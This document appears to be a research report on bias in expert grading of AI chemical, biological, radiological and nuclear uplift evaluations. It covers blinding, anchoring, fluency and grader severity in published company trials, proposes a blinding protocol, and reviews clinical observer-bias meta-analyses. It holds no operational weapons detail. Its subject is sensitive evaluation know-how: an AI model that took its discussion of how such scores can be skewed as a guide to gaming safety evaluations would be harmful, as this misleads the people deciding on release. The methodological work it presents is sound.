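# Blinding, anchoring and prior beliefs in expert grading of AI weapons evaluations

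## How specialists grade AI weapons evaluations and where bias enters

AI developers, research institutes and governments test whether AI models help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Many of these tests end with a specialist, called the grader in this report, who reads a written answer or plan and gives it a numerical score. Some studies call this person an adjudicator, rater or subject-matter expert. A common design is the uplift study, an experiment comparing people who have an AI model with people who have only other resources, usually the internet. Each group is called an arm. If the arm with the model scores higher, researchers interpret the difference as uplift, the extra capability the model provides.

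Companies use these scores when deciding whether to release a model and with what restrictions. A score can change for reasons unrelated to the answer's quality, such as the grader knowing which study arm produced it, liking the prose, or having just read a much worse answer. Few studies have directly tested for such biases in weapons graders, and much of the relevant evidence comes from other fields in which experts judge written work.

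### Why people do the grading

Graders have no answer key for a weapons plan, because a competent scientist could reach the goal by many routes. Pencharz, Flesch and Sandbrink describe this problem with long laboratory instructions in *Long-Form Tasks*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem and cost almost nothing to mark, but they mostly measure knowledge. A model can do well on them and still be poor at guiding a person through a long procedure.

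No one can check a weapons plan by carrying it out. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), a team from Amazon and the firm Nemesys Insights, ran an uplift study with 527 participants. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, they describe their experts' feasibility scores as "projective", meaning predictions about attacks that nobody may ever attempt. Graders therefore get no feedback from events, so a mistaken idea of what is feasible can persist through any number of gradings.

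An autograder, a language model that marks answers against a rubric of written scoring criteria, can do part of the grading. When Pencharz and colleagues had human experts re-mark a sample of plant-engineering solutions that their autograder had passed as feasible, the experts downgraded more than 70% of them. Most of the disagreement concerned one detail that the rubric required and the autograder tended to overlook. The autograder also sometimes credited answers with information they did not contain, and it would mark down valid methods that the rubric's writers had not thought of. Those tests used models from late 2024, so the exact figure is probably out of date. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities* (2025), Persaud, Lee and colleagues at the research organisation RAND also wanted a more rigorous study of accuracy before drawing firm conclusions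 about their own autograder. In the September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the document published alongside the model, Anthropic cautioned that automatic scoring in one biology test may exclude valid approaches and pass some that would not work.

### What graders score

In expert red teaming, specialists play the attacker, develop a scenario with the model, and then score the help it gave them. In its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic used an uplift scale from 0 (nothing beyond textbooks or a simple web search) to 4 (insight comparable to a world-leading expert), and a feasibility scale from 0 to 3. The expert is both participant and grader, and necessarily knows that an AI was involved.

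Other graders score plans that participants wrote with or without a model. In RAND's red-team study, *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024), biology and security experts marked plans from 15 teams on a scale from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). In OpenAI's *Building an early warning system for LLM-aided biological threat creation* (2024), 100 participants did narrower tasks and received separate marks for accuracy, completeness and innovation. For one of its uplift trials, Anthropic used something closer to a checklist, a 96-point rubric with 18 critical failures, any one of which would make the whole procedure fail. A checklist relies less on general impression than a single mark for a whole plan, but graders still have to decide whether a passage meets each item.

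Graders may also estimate the probability that an entire plan would succeed. Gupta and colleagues had graders mark each stage of a plan for accuracy and completeness, then estimate the likelihood, from 0 to 100%, that it would deliver the weapon and that it would cause mass casualties. A rubric probably can't define the difference between 12% and 20%, so graders have to rely on their own sense of how often such attempts fail.

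| Study | Scale | Result that raises concern |
|---|---|---|
| Mouton and colleagues | 1–9, feasibility | A significant difference between arms |
| OpenAI | 1–10, accuracy | A score of 8 or more |
| Pencharz and colleagues | 0–10, success | A score of 5 or more, which counts as feasible |
| Gupta and colleagues | 11-point marks and 0–100% likelihoods | A significant gain of at least 10% of the scale; likelihoods above historical rates |
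| Anthropic, red teaming | 0–4, uplift | A median of 2 or more for known weapons |

### One answer from submission to final score

The fluency effect is the tendency to rate smooth, well-organised or confident text as more correct than its content warrants, and it may affect the scores of plans written with a model's help. OpenAI noticed that participants with the model wrote longer answers, and acknowledged that their higher completeness scores might reflect how much they had written down, since people searching the internet do not record every detail they find. Experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview for Anthropic complained that the model stated speculative predictions as confidently as established steps, which removes a cue that a reader might use to find the weak points.

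Before grading, organisers may blind the graders by withholding any information that could sway them, especially which arm or model produced an answer. Both OpenAI and the Amazon team blinded their graders, and Amazon's facilitators also deleted phrases such as "the LLM told me" from the plans. Graders may still guess the source from the vocabulary and layout, which these deletions don't change.

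Graders start reading a plan with prior beliefs about AI or the feasibility of such weapons. A grader who doubts that any amateur could build one gives lower marks in every arm. An opinion about AI can favour one arm only if the grader knows or suspects which answers had AI help. Grading instructions leave room for both kinds of belief to affect the marks. Gupta and colleagues told graders not to penalise terse bullet points if they felt fairly sure that the participant could have added the detail with more time. This is reasonable when participants had only a few hours, but it makes part of the mark a judgment about the participant.

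While marking, graders are open to anchoring, in which a number or judgment they have already seen influences their next judgment. A bad mark for an early stage can lower the marks for later ones, so Gupta and colleagues instructed graders to assess each stage as if everything before it had succeeded. OpenAI's accuracy rubric instead gave participants who missed a preliminary step no points for the more advanced steps in that category. That rule makes sense because a failed step would stop a real attempt, but it also means that one harsh judgment of an early step can lose a participant the points for later ones. The previous plan can also affect the next plan's mark, either by drawing it towards the previous mark or by making the next plan look better or worse by contrast.

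Workload can also affect grading. The Amazon study produced roughly 700 plans, and at least four experts read each one. Shared among 67 experts, that is around 40 readings each, with several marks per reading. Tired graders may skim, and their standards may drift during a session or over a project. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) warn in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting such tests, that graders with too little time may give superficial or inconsistent marks. Their model example of good reporting includes random ordering, which does not reduce fatigue but does stop the plans read by tired graders from coming mostly from one arm of the study.

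Narrow tasks need fewer graders. Walsh (2024) pointed out in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that one or two people can practically evaluate 100 responses to a specific scenario, whereas RAND's open-ended plans needed many experts. Having one main grader means every answer is held to the same standard, but that person's quirks can also affect every grade.

Finally, the organisers combine the marks. Gupta and colleagues called in an additional grader when two scores differed by at least 3 points on the 11-point scale, or by 30 percentage points on a likelihood, and then averaged all the ratings. This catches disagreements between graders but not errors they share. Inter-rater agreement, a measure of how closely independent graders' scores match, has the same limitation, because two graders who both overrate polished prose will give similar scores.

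RAND used a Delphi process, in which experts score alone, hear one another's reasons and then score again. The expert with the lowest score spoke first, followed by the one with the highest. Mouton and colleagues report that scores fell by an average of more than 0.5 points after the discussion, over twice the 0.22-point difference between the arms. One team finished too late for its plan to be discussed and took first place with 5.24, just ahead of a plan that scored 5.11 after discussion. An average reduction would have dropped it from first place. The discussion may well have exposed real flaws, making the lower scores more accurate, but a score given without it isn't comparable with the rest.

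### A simple equation for a score

All of these influences fit into one line:

**score = true quality + grader severity + effect of arm knowledge + effect of style + effect of order + noise**

Severity is how far a grader's average score is above or below other graders', so a harsh grader has a negative value. The order term covers anchoring on earlier answers, fatigue and drift. Noise is whatever would change if the same grader marked the same answer again on another day. Prior belief has no separate term. Scepticism about weapons in general is counted in severity, and a view about AI is counted in the effect of knowing which arm an answer came from. Adding graders and answers reduces the noise but not a bias that all the graders share.

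Uplift is the difference between two averages, so anything that adds the same amount to both arms' scores cancels out. In an invented example, the true mean is 5.0 without the model and 5.5 with it, an uplift of 0.5.

| Invented case | Mean without model | Mean with model | Apparent uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate grading | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| Grader one point too harsh throughout | 4.0 | 4.5 | 0.5 |
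| 0.4-point bonus for answers thought to be AI-assisted | 5.0 | 5.9 | 0.9 |
| 0.4-point penalty for answers thought to be AI-assisted | 5.0 | 5.1 | 0.1 |

A grader who is a full point too harsh on every answer doesn't change the apparent uplift. A bonus of only 0.4 points for answers from the model arm nearly doubles it, and a penalty of the same size almost erases it. The bonus and penalty rows assume that graders identify every answer's arm correctly. If they only guess, the distortion equals the bonus multiplied by the difference between the share of model-arm answers they suspect of AI help and the share of internet-only answers they suspect. For example, if they suspect three quarters of the model-arm answers and a quarter of the internet-only answers, the distortion is 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, and the apparent uplift is 0.7. Good blinding brings the two shares together, which removes the distortion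 even if the graders' opinions about AI don't change.

Severity becomes a serious problem when scores are compared with a fixed threshold. Suppose, still with invented numbers, that a company treats any mean above 5.2 as dangerous. The model arm exceeds that threshold with an accurate mean of 5.5 but falls below it with the harsh grader's 4.5. This can affect real studies. On four of OpenAI's five tasks, very few answers scored 9 or 10, so a grader one point harsher would have left hardly any at the 8-point level of concern.

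In the Amazon results, the technical experts put the average chance of mass casualties from model-assisted biological plans at 2.6%, while the experts in terrorist and criminal operations put it at 19.6%. Gupta and colleagues set the threshold at 4%, based on the record of past plots. Their rule used the lower figure, so the plans fell below the threshold, although the operational experts' figure was nearly five times as high as the threshold. It is unclear which group was closer to the truth, and the gap may come from differences in knowledge as much as from differences in how severely they grade.

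A grader's severity cancels exactly in a comparison between arms only if scores are additive, as in the equation. Mouton and colleagues instead took the square root of the product of the biology and security marks. Suppose a biology grader takes one point off every plan's biology mark. A plan with true marks of 5 and 5 drops from 5.0 to 4.5, but a plan with 2 for biology and 5 for security drops from 3.2 to 2.2. The weaker plan loses almost twice as much, so if one arm has more plans with weak biology, a uniformly harsh grader widens the gap between the arms.

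The terms are hard to separate because nobody observes true quality directly. Statistical models can estimate severity when several graders mark the same answers. Organisers can also plant a control response, an answer of known origin or quality placed among the others to test the graders. Or they can use a calibration set, a group of answers with agreed scores, to train, qualify or monitor graders. In an exercise in Anthropic's September card, teams of biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, devised a defence against a crop disease, and graders could not reliably tell the specialists' plans from the generalists'. Anthropic interprets this to mean that the model had largely closed the expertise gap, but scores too noisy to show a real gap would have looked much the same. A few control responses of known quality would help to distinguish between the two explanations.

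### What errors in each direction cost

Scores that overstate danger delay useful models or burden them with restrictions that legitimate researchers have to work around. Scores that understate it let a developer release a harmful model without adequate safeguards. After the radiological results in the Amazon study crossed the thresholds, the company retrained the model, updated its content filters and tested again before wider release. If harsh grading had kept those scores below the thresholds, the company might not have made these changes. OpenAI argues that a missed danger may do far more harm than a false alarm. That is a good reason to set low thresholds, which outsiders can see and dispute, but not to tolerate graders who lean towards alarm, because then nobody knows how much caution a score already includes.

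Such a decision can rest on very few people's judgments. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agreed with Anthropic that the model probably could not replace the rare specialists needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon, but objected that this conclusion leaned too heavily on subjective judgments from few experts, only three of them for chemical weapons. According to Anthropic, two of those three rated the model's help as comparable to a knowledgeable expert's, a 3 on the uplift scale, and the third gave it 0. The median is 3 and the mean is 2. Each expert rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model, so the split could reflect differences in the sessions, in how severely the experts graded or in their beliefs about AI, and three scores are too few to tell which.

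## Blinding in published weapons evaluations, from the studies' own reports

Four companies' accounts of trials with human participants, published between January 2024 and November 2026, differ in what they report about blinding. OpenAI and Amazon state that their graders did not know which trial arm each answer came from. Reflection AI and Anthropic describe their rubrics and graders but do not mention blinding.

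### OpenAI's study of January 2024

OpenAI recruited 50 biologists with doctorates and laboratory experience, and 50 students with at least one university biology course. Half of each group, chosen at random, could use only the internet. The other half could also use GPT-4, the company's main model at the time. The biologists in that half used a research version that did not refuse dangerous questions. Everyone did five written tasks in random order, each about a different stage of creating a biological threat.

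For OpenAI's study, specialists at Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, wrote the tasks and rubrics, and a Gryphon expert graded the answers on 10-point scales. OpenAI describes the blinding only in a parenthetical remark that graders "did not see whether a response was aided by a model". OpenAI does not say whether the graders knew which answers came from students, whether anyone edited the answers before grading, or whether the graders could guess which answers were model-aided. The graders probably knew the study's purpose, since Gryphon had also trained the participants.

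Blinding may have worked less well for some answers than for others, because some may have carried clues to the participant's arm. When OpenAI's staff read a sample of conversations, they found that the research version wrote longer lists than the standard model (18 items against 10 in one example), gave more figures, and cited web addresses, some of them invented. Participants who copied this material into their answers would have copied the clues too. But a small share of the model arm never used the model, and their answers would have looked like those of participants without it.

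Access to the model raised mean accuracy by 0.88 points for the biologists and 0.25 for the students. Completeness rose by 0.82 and 0.41, though participants with the model also wrote longer answers. None of these differences was statistically significant after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance threshold by the number of tests. Five measures, five tasks and two groups make 50 tests, so if OpenAI corrected for all of them, the usual 5% threshold fell to 0.1%. OpenAI notes in a footnote that the accuracy difference would have been significant if it had tested only total accuracy, with no correction.

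With differences this small, even a modest grading bias could matter. If graders gave an extra half point to answers they thought were AI-assisted, and suspected three quarters of the model arm and a quarter of the internet arm, as in the earlier example, they would inflate the difference between the arms by 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 points. That is the students' entire gain. The bonus would have to be about 1.8 points to produce the biologists' 0.88, which is much less plausible. A penalty for suspected AI use would instead have hidden real uplift. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that its graders leaned either way, but OpenAI reports no check that would have detected such a bias.

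Later descriptions of the study are not always reliable. Gupta and colleagues write in their review of earlier work that OpenAI relied on qualitative judgments without control groups or randomisation, but their own comparison table correctly lists the study as a randomised trial.

### Amazon's study of July 2026

The study that Gupta and colleagues ran for Amazon was much larger, with separate scenarios for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It had three arms:

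- The crossover group spent six hours writing a plan with only the internet, then returned for a four-hour session to revise it with the model.
- The control group wrote a plan with only the internet and did not return.
- The treatment group had the model from the start and did not return.

The researchers measure what they call generative uplift, the model's help in writing a plan from scratch, by comparing the treatment group's plans with everyone else's first-day plans. They measure revisionist uplift, its help in improving an existing plan, by comparing the crossover group's second versions with their first. No group revised its plans without the model, so revisionist uplift also includes any improvements people would have made without it in four more hours.

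A gain counted as material only if it was statistically significant and at least 10% of the scale in both comparisons. Only the radiological plans met that threshold. Biological and nuclear plans showed no material uplift. In the chemical scenario, revising with the model improved the operational side of the plans (carrying out the attack without being caught) but not the science.

A panel of technical experts scored the science, and a separate panel of operational experts scored the chances of evading the police and carrying out each stage. Both panels estimated whether the whole plan would succeed. Neither panel knew whether a participant had used the model.

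Besides withholding the label, Amazon's organisers had participants in every arm fill in the same online form, in the first person and the future tense, after seeing a sample plan that showed how much detail to give. This probably helped the blinding more than deleting remarks such as "the LLM told me". If one in ten plans from the model arm kept such a remark, and graders gave each of those plans an extra 0.4 points, the arm's average would rise by only 0.04. A recognisable style in most of the plans could shift the average several times as far, and a common form removes at least some of that style.

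The facilitators who cleaned the plans had also run the sessions, so they knew who had used the model. While cleaning the plans, they also checked that each one was complete. A facilitator who expected more from people with the model could have unintentionally pressed them harder to fill in gaps. The text that graders saw would then have differed in a way the model did not cause. The plans went through a second quality check before grading, but the paper does not say whether the people who did it knew which participants had used the model.

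In one table the researchers call their expert evaluation "double-blind". In medicine that term usually means that neither the participants nor the people assessing them know who received the treatment. Amazon's participants knew whether they were talking to a chatbot, although an alias, FarSite, hid the model's identity and developer from them. Elsewhere in the paper the researchers write "group-blind", which describes the grading better.

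The crossover design could have unblinded some graders, because a grader who received both versions of a participant's plan would have noticed the resemblance and could have guessed that the fuller one was written second, with the model's help. Each domain had 11 or 12 technical experts, and normally two graded each plan, so the organisers had enough people to give the two versions to different graders, but the paper does not report whether they did.

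The other feature is a four-point rating of whether model-assisted work reached the level of an expert teacher. The paper describes this rating only for plans written with the model. If graders saw the question only on those plans, they could tell from it that the model had been used. The paper also calls the rated material both "plans" and "conversations", and a grader who reads a conversation with a chatbot knows that a model was involved. The share rated expert-level or better was 69% for chemical, 68% for radiological, 26% for nuclear and 19% for biological work. Without the same rating for internet-only plans, readers can't tell how much of that quality came from the model.

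The main finding is less vulnerable to grader bias, because a gain had to be at least one point on the 11-point scales to count as material. With the same pattern of suspicion as in the OpenAI example, graders would need to add two points to every suspected plan to produce a material gain where none existed. A modest penalty could still hide a material gain. If the true gain were 1.2 points and graders took half a point off every suspected plan, the measured gain would be 0.95, just below the one-point threshold.

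The paper lists 46 technical and 32 operational experts, 78 in total, but gives 67 in its conclusion. Double counting probably explains the difference, because the radiological and nuclear panels had 11 technical experts each, largely the same people, and counting those 11 once gives 67. The group sizes also add up to 531 participants rather than 527. Neither discrepancy is large enough to matter to the results.

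### Trials reported without any mention of blinding

Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a smaller trial of Beam, the US company's first model with freely downloadable weights. The trial tested whether Beam would help novices more than Kimi K3, a model that was already available. Twenty people with no scientific background had five hours to write a laboratory plan for a dangerous biological task, ten using only Beam and ten using only Kimi K3. There was no internet-only group, so the trial can't measure uplift over the internet.

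Nemesys Insights, the firm that worked on Amazon's study, built the rubric with two outside specialists. The rubric had 14 weighted pass-or-fail indicators, which made up 80% of the final score. The other 20% depended on how far the plan got through the required sequence. The designers left out several important indicators so that the rubric would not become a guide. One expert applied the rubric to all 20 plans.

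Aliases hid the models' names from the participants. Reflection does not report whether the expert knew which model was used for each plan. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 and the Beam group 0.4, but both medians were zero because eight of the ten Kimi plans and nine of the ten Beam plans scored zero. One Kimi plan scored 56, and without it that group's average would have been about 1.

Almost all of the difference between the groups therefore depends on how one person marked one plan. Pass-or-fail indicators leave less room for favouritism than a mark for general impression, and favouritism alone is unlikely to explain a score of 56 among zeros. Still, Reflection had an interest in its own model looking no more dangerous than competing models, and blinding the expert would have taken almost no effort with 20 plans. Reflection AI treats the difference as slight evidence in Beam's favour. Its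 firmer conclusion, that neither model gives novices material help, depends on the zeros, and blinding would not correct for an expert who was too strict with everyone.

Anthropic describes two trials in its April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview. In the first, biologists with doctorates wrote a long laboratory protocol, which graders checked for the 18 critical failures in a rubric. Six biologists had only the internet, ten had the older model Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also wrote five protocols on its own. Protocols averaged 6.6 critical failures with Opus 4.6, 4.3 with Mythos Preview, and 4.0 when Mythos Preview wrote them alone. Anthropic does not say whether the graders knew which arm a protocol came from, which model was used, or whether a person had written it. It also compares these results with an earlier trial of Claude Opus 4.5. If graders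 marked that trial's protocols as they came in, they could have known the model from the date, even if the organisers hid its name.

In the second trial, all ten participants had Mythos Preview and wrote plans for catastrophic scenarios. Several outside experts graded each plan independently, and Anthropic would have considered it notable if they judged even one plan both credible and "substantially uplifted by the model". The graders had to know that a model was involved before they could judge how much it helped. They also compared the results with those of earlier models, which required a rough idea of which model was used. This design produces useful comments, such as that the model elaborated on unworkable ideas instead of challenging them. But a grader's opinion of AI directly affects the uplift judgment, and the trial has no second arm to compare that judgment with.

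Trials of this kind were rare until recently. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of a comparison of seven AI companies by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, lists a trial for only one company, Anthropic. (OpenAI's 2024 study does not appear, presumably because the comparison was about newer models.) In Anthropic's trial, groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the results with a detailed rubric. The entry does not mention blinding. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* recommends that Anthropic expand its human-run evaluations. If companies follow this advice, more release decisions will depend on how such trials are graded.

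### A full blinding protocol

None of the four companies describes a complete procedure. The procedure below combines what OpenAI and Amazon did with ordinary practice in clinical trials, adapted to written plans.

Organisers should first hide which trial arm a response came from. When a trial compares several models, they should also hide the model, because a grader may have heard that one is more capable or may work for its developer. They should hide the type of author too, because graders may assume that an expert who wrote a terse passage could have said more, but read the same passage from a student as ignorance. Amazon's instruction to forgive short bullet points when the writer could probably have expanded them makes this more likely.

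The hypothesis is hard to hide from graders, because any specialist who receives a stack of amateur weapons plans in 2026 will guess that the study is about AI. Organisers can still withhold the result they expect, the score that would count as dangerous, and the share of plans that came from each study arm. Graders should not see one another's scores before giving their own.

The work then goes in this order:

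1. **Fix the rules.** Before anyone grades a plan, the organisers write down the rubric, the reasons for excluding a plan and the statistical analysis.
2. **Appoint a key holder.** This person gives each plan a random code and keeps the only list that links codes to participants, arms and models. The key holder does not grade, edit or analyse, and preferably does not work for the company whose model is on trial.
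3. **Collect plans in one format.** Every participant uses the same form and headings, as in Amazon's study, and instructions in every arm ask participants not to mention their sources of help.
4. **Clean the text.** An editor who sees only the codes applies one written set of rules to every plan, deleting remarks about chatbots or search engines and making fonts, headings and bullet points uniform. The editor does not correct, shorten or reword the content. A second person compares each cleaned plan with the original.
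5. **Distribute the plans.** Software shuffles them so that each batch contains every arm, and sends two versions of the same plan to different graders.
6. **Grade and lock.** Graders work alone and answer the same questions about every plan. Once they have submitted all their scores, the software locks them, and only then does it ask the graders to guess each plan's arm.
7. **Analyse, then open the key.** An analyst settles any exclusions and runs the main comparison with the arms labelled X and Y. The key holder then reveals which is which.
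8. **Ask about the model last.** If the organisers want to know how the model helped, graders can now read the conversations and give a second rating. The first one stays as it was.

The fourth step involves a compromise, because invented references and oddly precise figures suggest that a chatbot was involved but are also errors that a grader ought to mark down. Removing them would improve the blinding but make the plan look better than it was, so the editor should leave them in, even though some plans will remain recognisable. Rewriting every plan in a uniform style would hide more, but the editor might clarify a muddled step or remove a warning, and the graders would then be marking the editor's work as well as the participant's.

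Sometimes the key holder will have to open part of the key early, for example when a grader reports that a plan seems to draw on real experience or restricted information and someone must find out who wrote it. The key holder can give the name to the study's security officer without telling the graders which arm the plan came from. If the study logs each such case, readers can judge whether the graders stayed blinded.

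Blinding is particularly difficult in weapons studies because organisers want as few people as possible to read the plans, and a small team may have to give one person two jobs. Having the analyst also edit the text does limited harm if the analyst doesn't have the blinding key, but a grader who has the key is no longer blinded.

### What the STREAM standard asks for

Readers can assess blinding only if developers report it. STREAM, the 2025 reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, has 28 criteria, including three on human grading. A report earns half a point for meeting a criterion's minimum requirement and a full point if it also gives all or most of the remaining detail.

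| Subject | Minimum | Also needed for full credit |
|---|---|---|
| Graders | Their qualifications and any institutional affiliation | How many there were, and the method of recruitment |
| Grading process | The content of the instructions and rubric, and whether grading was blind | The number of independent graders per item, and the method for settling disagreements |
| Agreement | Whether graders agreed closely | A statistic such as Cohen's kappa, or a reason for leaving it out and a description of the disagreements |

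Stating whether graders were blinded is thus part of STREAM's minimum, and a report that leaves this out gets no credit for the grading process, however well it describes the rest. But STREAM assesses how openly developers report their tests rather than how good the tests are, so its template gives the same credit for "was" blinded and "was not" blinded. A developer doesn't have to explain what it hid, how it cleaned the text or whether graders correctly guessed what was hidden, so OpenAI's single parenthetical remark would meet the blinding requirement.

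McCaslin and colleagues supply sample text for each criterion. In the sample on the grading process, three graders mark each answer without knowing whether a person or a model wrote it, spend an average of eight minutes on each question, and disagree on 23% of the questions. These figures, and the agreement statistic of 0.81 in the next sample, illustrate good reporting and do not come from any real evaluation.

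The first version of the STREAM standard applies to benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions that the model answers itself. It does not formally cover uplift studies or red teaming, where human graders matter most. For uplift studies, McCaslin and colleagues interviewed people who had run them and published preliminary advice on designing tasks, recruiting participants, keeping the control group away from AI, and training people to use the model. The advice does not include blinding the graders, but it refers readers to reporting guidelines for clinical trials. One of these, CONSORT, requires researchers to state who was blinded and how, which suits an uplift study better than STREAM's yes-or-no answer.

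OpenAI's and Amazon's accounts would meet STREAM's requirement to state whether grading was blind, but Reflection's and Anthropic's accounts of their trials would not, though STREAM was not written for any of them. None of the four accounts includes a measure of inter-rater agreement. Reflection's trial had only one grader, so there was no agreement to measure.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, scored three company reports from spring 2025 against the STREAM standard. The reports covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and all three predated STREAM. Of the 23 criteria compared, eight were fully met by at least one report, another eight were partly met by at least one, and seven were met by none. Even the best-documented individual evaluations in the o3 and Opus 4 reports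 at least partly met only about half of the criteria that applied to them, and the best in the Gemini report met 5 of 19.

Reed and colleagues discuss three gaps at length: missing sample questions, incomplete accounts of how testers prompted the model, and no statement of what results would have changed the company's conclusion. Like STREAM, they left out uplift studies and red teaming, so readers cannot tell from their scores whether companies blind the people who grade weapons plans.

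The three reviewers' own scoring was also expert grading, and it could not be blind because anyone who reads a company's report knows whose it is. Instead, for most evaluations, two of them scored separately and wrote down their reasons before all three met to settle differences, by majority vote if necessary. They then sent the results to each company's safety team for objections. They still expected reasonable people using the same rubric to disagree with some of their scores.

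## Controlled comparisons of assessors who know the condition and assessors who do not

The cleanest way to measure how knowing the trial arm affects an assessor's judgment is to have two people judge the same material, only one of whom knows which arm it came from. None of the four companies' trials described above included such a comparison. The evidence comes from clinical trials with two sets of assessors, from forensic examiners who received irrelevant details about a case, and from experiments that put false "AI" and "human" labels on texts.

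### Clinical trials with two sets of assessors

In a few clinical trials, two assessors judge the outcome, one who knows which treatment each patient received and one who doesn't. Asbjørn Hróbjartsson of the Nordic Cochrane Centre in Copenhagen and his colleagues searched for these trials and published three reviews, one for each type of outcome. Since both assessors see almost exactly the same patients, a gap between their judgments can't come from differences between patients or between well-run and badly run trials.

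*Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) compared blinded and unblinded assessors' odds ratios for yes-or-no outcomes, such as whether a wound had healed. An odds ratio here divides the odds of failure with the treatment by the odds of failure without it, so a lower figure means a more effective treatment. Across 21 trials with 4,391 patients, the unblinded assessors' odds ratios averaged 0.64 times the blinded assessors', an exaggeration of 36% (95% confidence interval 4% to 57%).

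To illustrate the size of the bias, suppose a trial has 100 patients in each group, and blinded assessors count 50 unhealed wounds in the untreated group and 40 in the treated group, an odds ratio of 0.67. An unblinded assessor with the average bias who also counted 50 in the untreated group would count only 30 in the treated group. The treatment would then appear to prevent 20 unhealed wounds instead of 10.

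In the real trials, the unblinded assessors counted 18% fewer failures than the blinded assessors among control patients and 35% fewer among treated patients. The leniency common to both groups reflects the assessors' general severity, and it mostly cancels when the groups are compared. The extra leniency towards treated patients is the effect of knowing who was treated.

Changing very few judgments would have removed this bias. Blinded and unblinded assessors agreed on a median of 78% of patients, and reclassifying a median of 3% of patients would have eliminated the difference between their estimates of the treatment effect. Weapons trials that depend on yes-or-no judgments of a few plans, such as Anthropic's second trial, are at least as vulnerable to this bias.

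Most weapons graders use rating scales. *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with measurement scale outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2013) compared blinded and unblinded assessors who used such scales in 16 trials with 2,854 patients. The unblinded assessors found a treatment effect 0.23 standard deviations larger than the blinded assessors did (interval 0.06 to 0.40). The blinded assessors found an average effect of 0.34 standard deviations, so the unblinded assessors exaggerated it by 68%. That percentage is very uncertain (14% to 230%) because it depends on the size of the true effect as well as on the bias.

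The largest gap, 1.10 standard deviations, came from a trial of a wrinkle filler. The doctor who had given the injections scored the patients in person, while three blinded investigators scored photographs. Part of that gap may reflect the difference between seeing a face and seeing a photograph. In the six trials where both assessors used the same procedure, the average gap was 0.09 standard deviations, with an interval from 0.24 in favour of the treatment to 0.06 against it. In the ten trials with different procedures, the average gap was 0.30. The two intervals overlap, and Hróbjartsson and colleagues did not conclude that procedure explained the bias. But weapons graders all read the same text, so the lower figure is probably the better guide to how much knowing the arm would, by itself, change their scores.

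The wrinkle trial also shows that close agreement between raters gives little protection against bias. The trial had the largest bias in the review, even though earlier research had found that different raters' scores on its scale matched closely (an intraclass correlation of 0.87).

The third review, *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2014), covered the time until an event, such as a fracture healing or a disease getting worse. In seven trials that compared a new treatment with a standard control, it found that unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit by 27% (7% to 43%). In four trials that compared a new oral form of a drug for an eye infection with the established intravenous form, unblinded assessors favoured the established form by a similar amount, though that interval just included no bias. Presumably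 the assessors expected less of a pill than of an infusion. If so, knowing which treatment a patient received moves scores towards the result the assessor expects, even when that result favours the established treatment.

Salazar, Moustgaard and colleagues later extended the search to 2024. In the 43 trials they could pool, covering both yes-or-no and scale outcomes, unblinded assessors exaggerated odds ratios by 29% (8% to 45%). In industry-funded trials, the exaggeration was 43%. This is a reason for caution about evaluations that AI developers pay for, although a drug company hopes to find a benefit and a developer may prefer to find no uplift.

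Even a fully blinded assessor can pick up bias from the person who prepares the material. *Reducing bias in open-label trials where blinded outcome assessment is not feasible* describes a blinded committee that works from case summaries written by a researcher who knows which trial arm the patient is in and may have played up or left out details. The paper therefore treats unbiased source material as a requirement separate from blinding. The Amazon facilitators who cleaned the plans were in the same position as that researcher.

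### Why a larger analysis found no average difference

Hróbjartsson was also the senior author of a much larger study, known as MetaBLIND, whose results conflicted with the earlier findings. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) drew on 142 meta-analyses containing 1,153 trials. Each meta-analysis combined trials of similar treatments, some with blinding and some without, so the researchers could compare the two kinds. In the 397 trials with subjective outcomes used to study assessor blinding, the ratio of odds ratios was 1.01, meaning that estimated treatment effects were almost the same with and without blinding. Exaggeration was also no greater for the more subjective outcomes.

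Other reviews give mixed results. Page, Higgins and colleagues (2016), in *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, also found a ratio of 1.01 when they pooled four earlier studies that compared different trials. Those studies, however, mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones such as death, which leave little room for bias. Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023), in *The impact of blinding on trial results*, pooled a larger set of studies and found exaggeration with both designs. For reports of drug side effects, *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* gives the most precise null result, with an interval that rules out an average exaggeration of more than about 6%.

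| Source | What it compares | Trials | Ratio (95% interval); below 1 means exaggeration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hróbjartsson and colleagues, yes-or-no outcomes | Assessors within a trial | 21 | 0.64 (0.43–0.96) |
| Salazar and colleagues | Assessors within a trial | 43 | 0.71 (0.55–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Assessors within a trial | 83 | 0.86 (0.81–0.92) |
| Pitre and colleagues | Different trials | 1,579 | 0.82 (0.71–0.96) |
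| Moustgaard and colleagues | Different trials | 397 | 1.01 (0.86–1.18) |
| *Influence of lack of blinding* | Different trials, side effects | 858 | 1.00 (0.94–1.07) |

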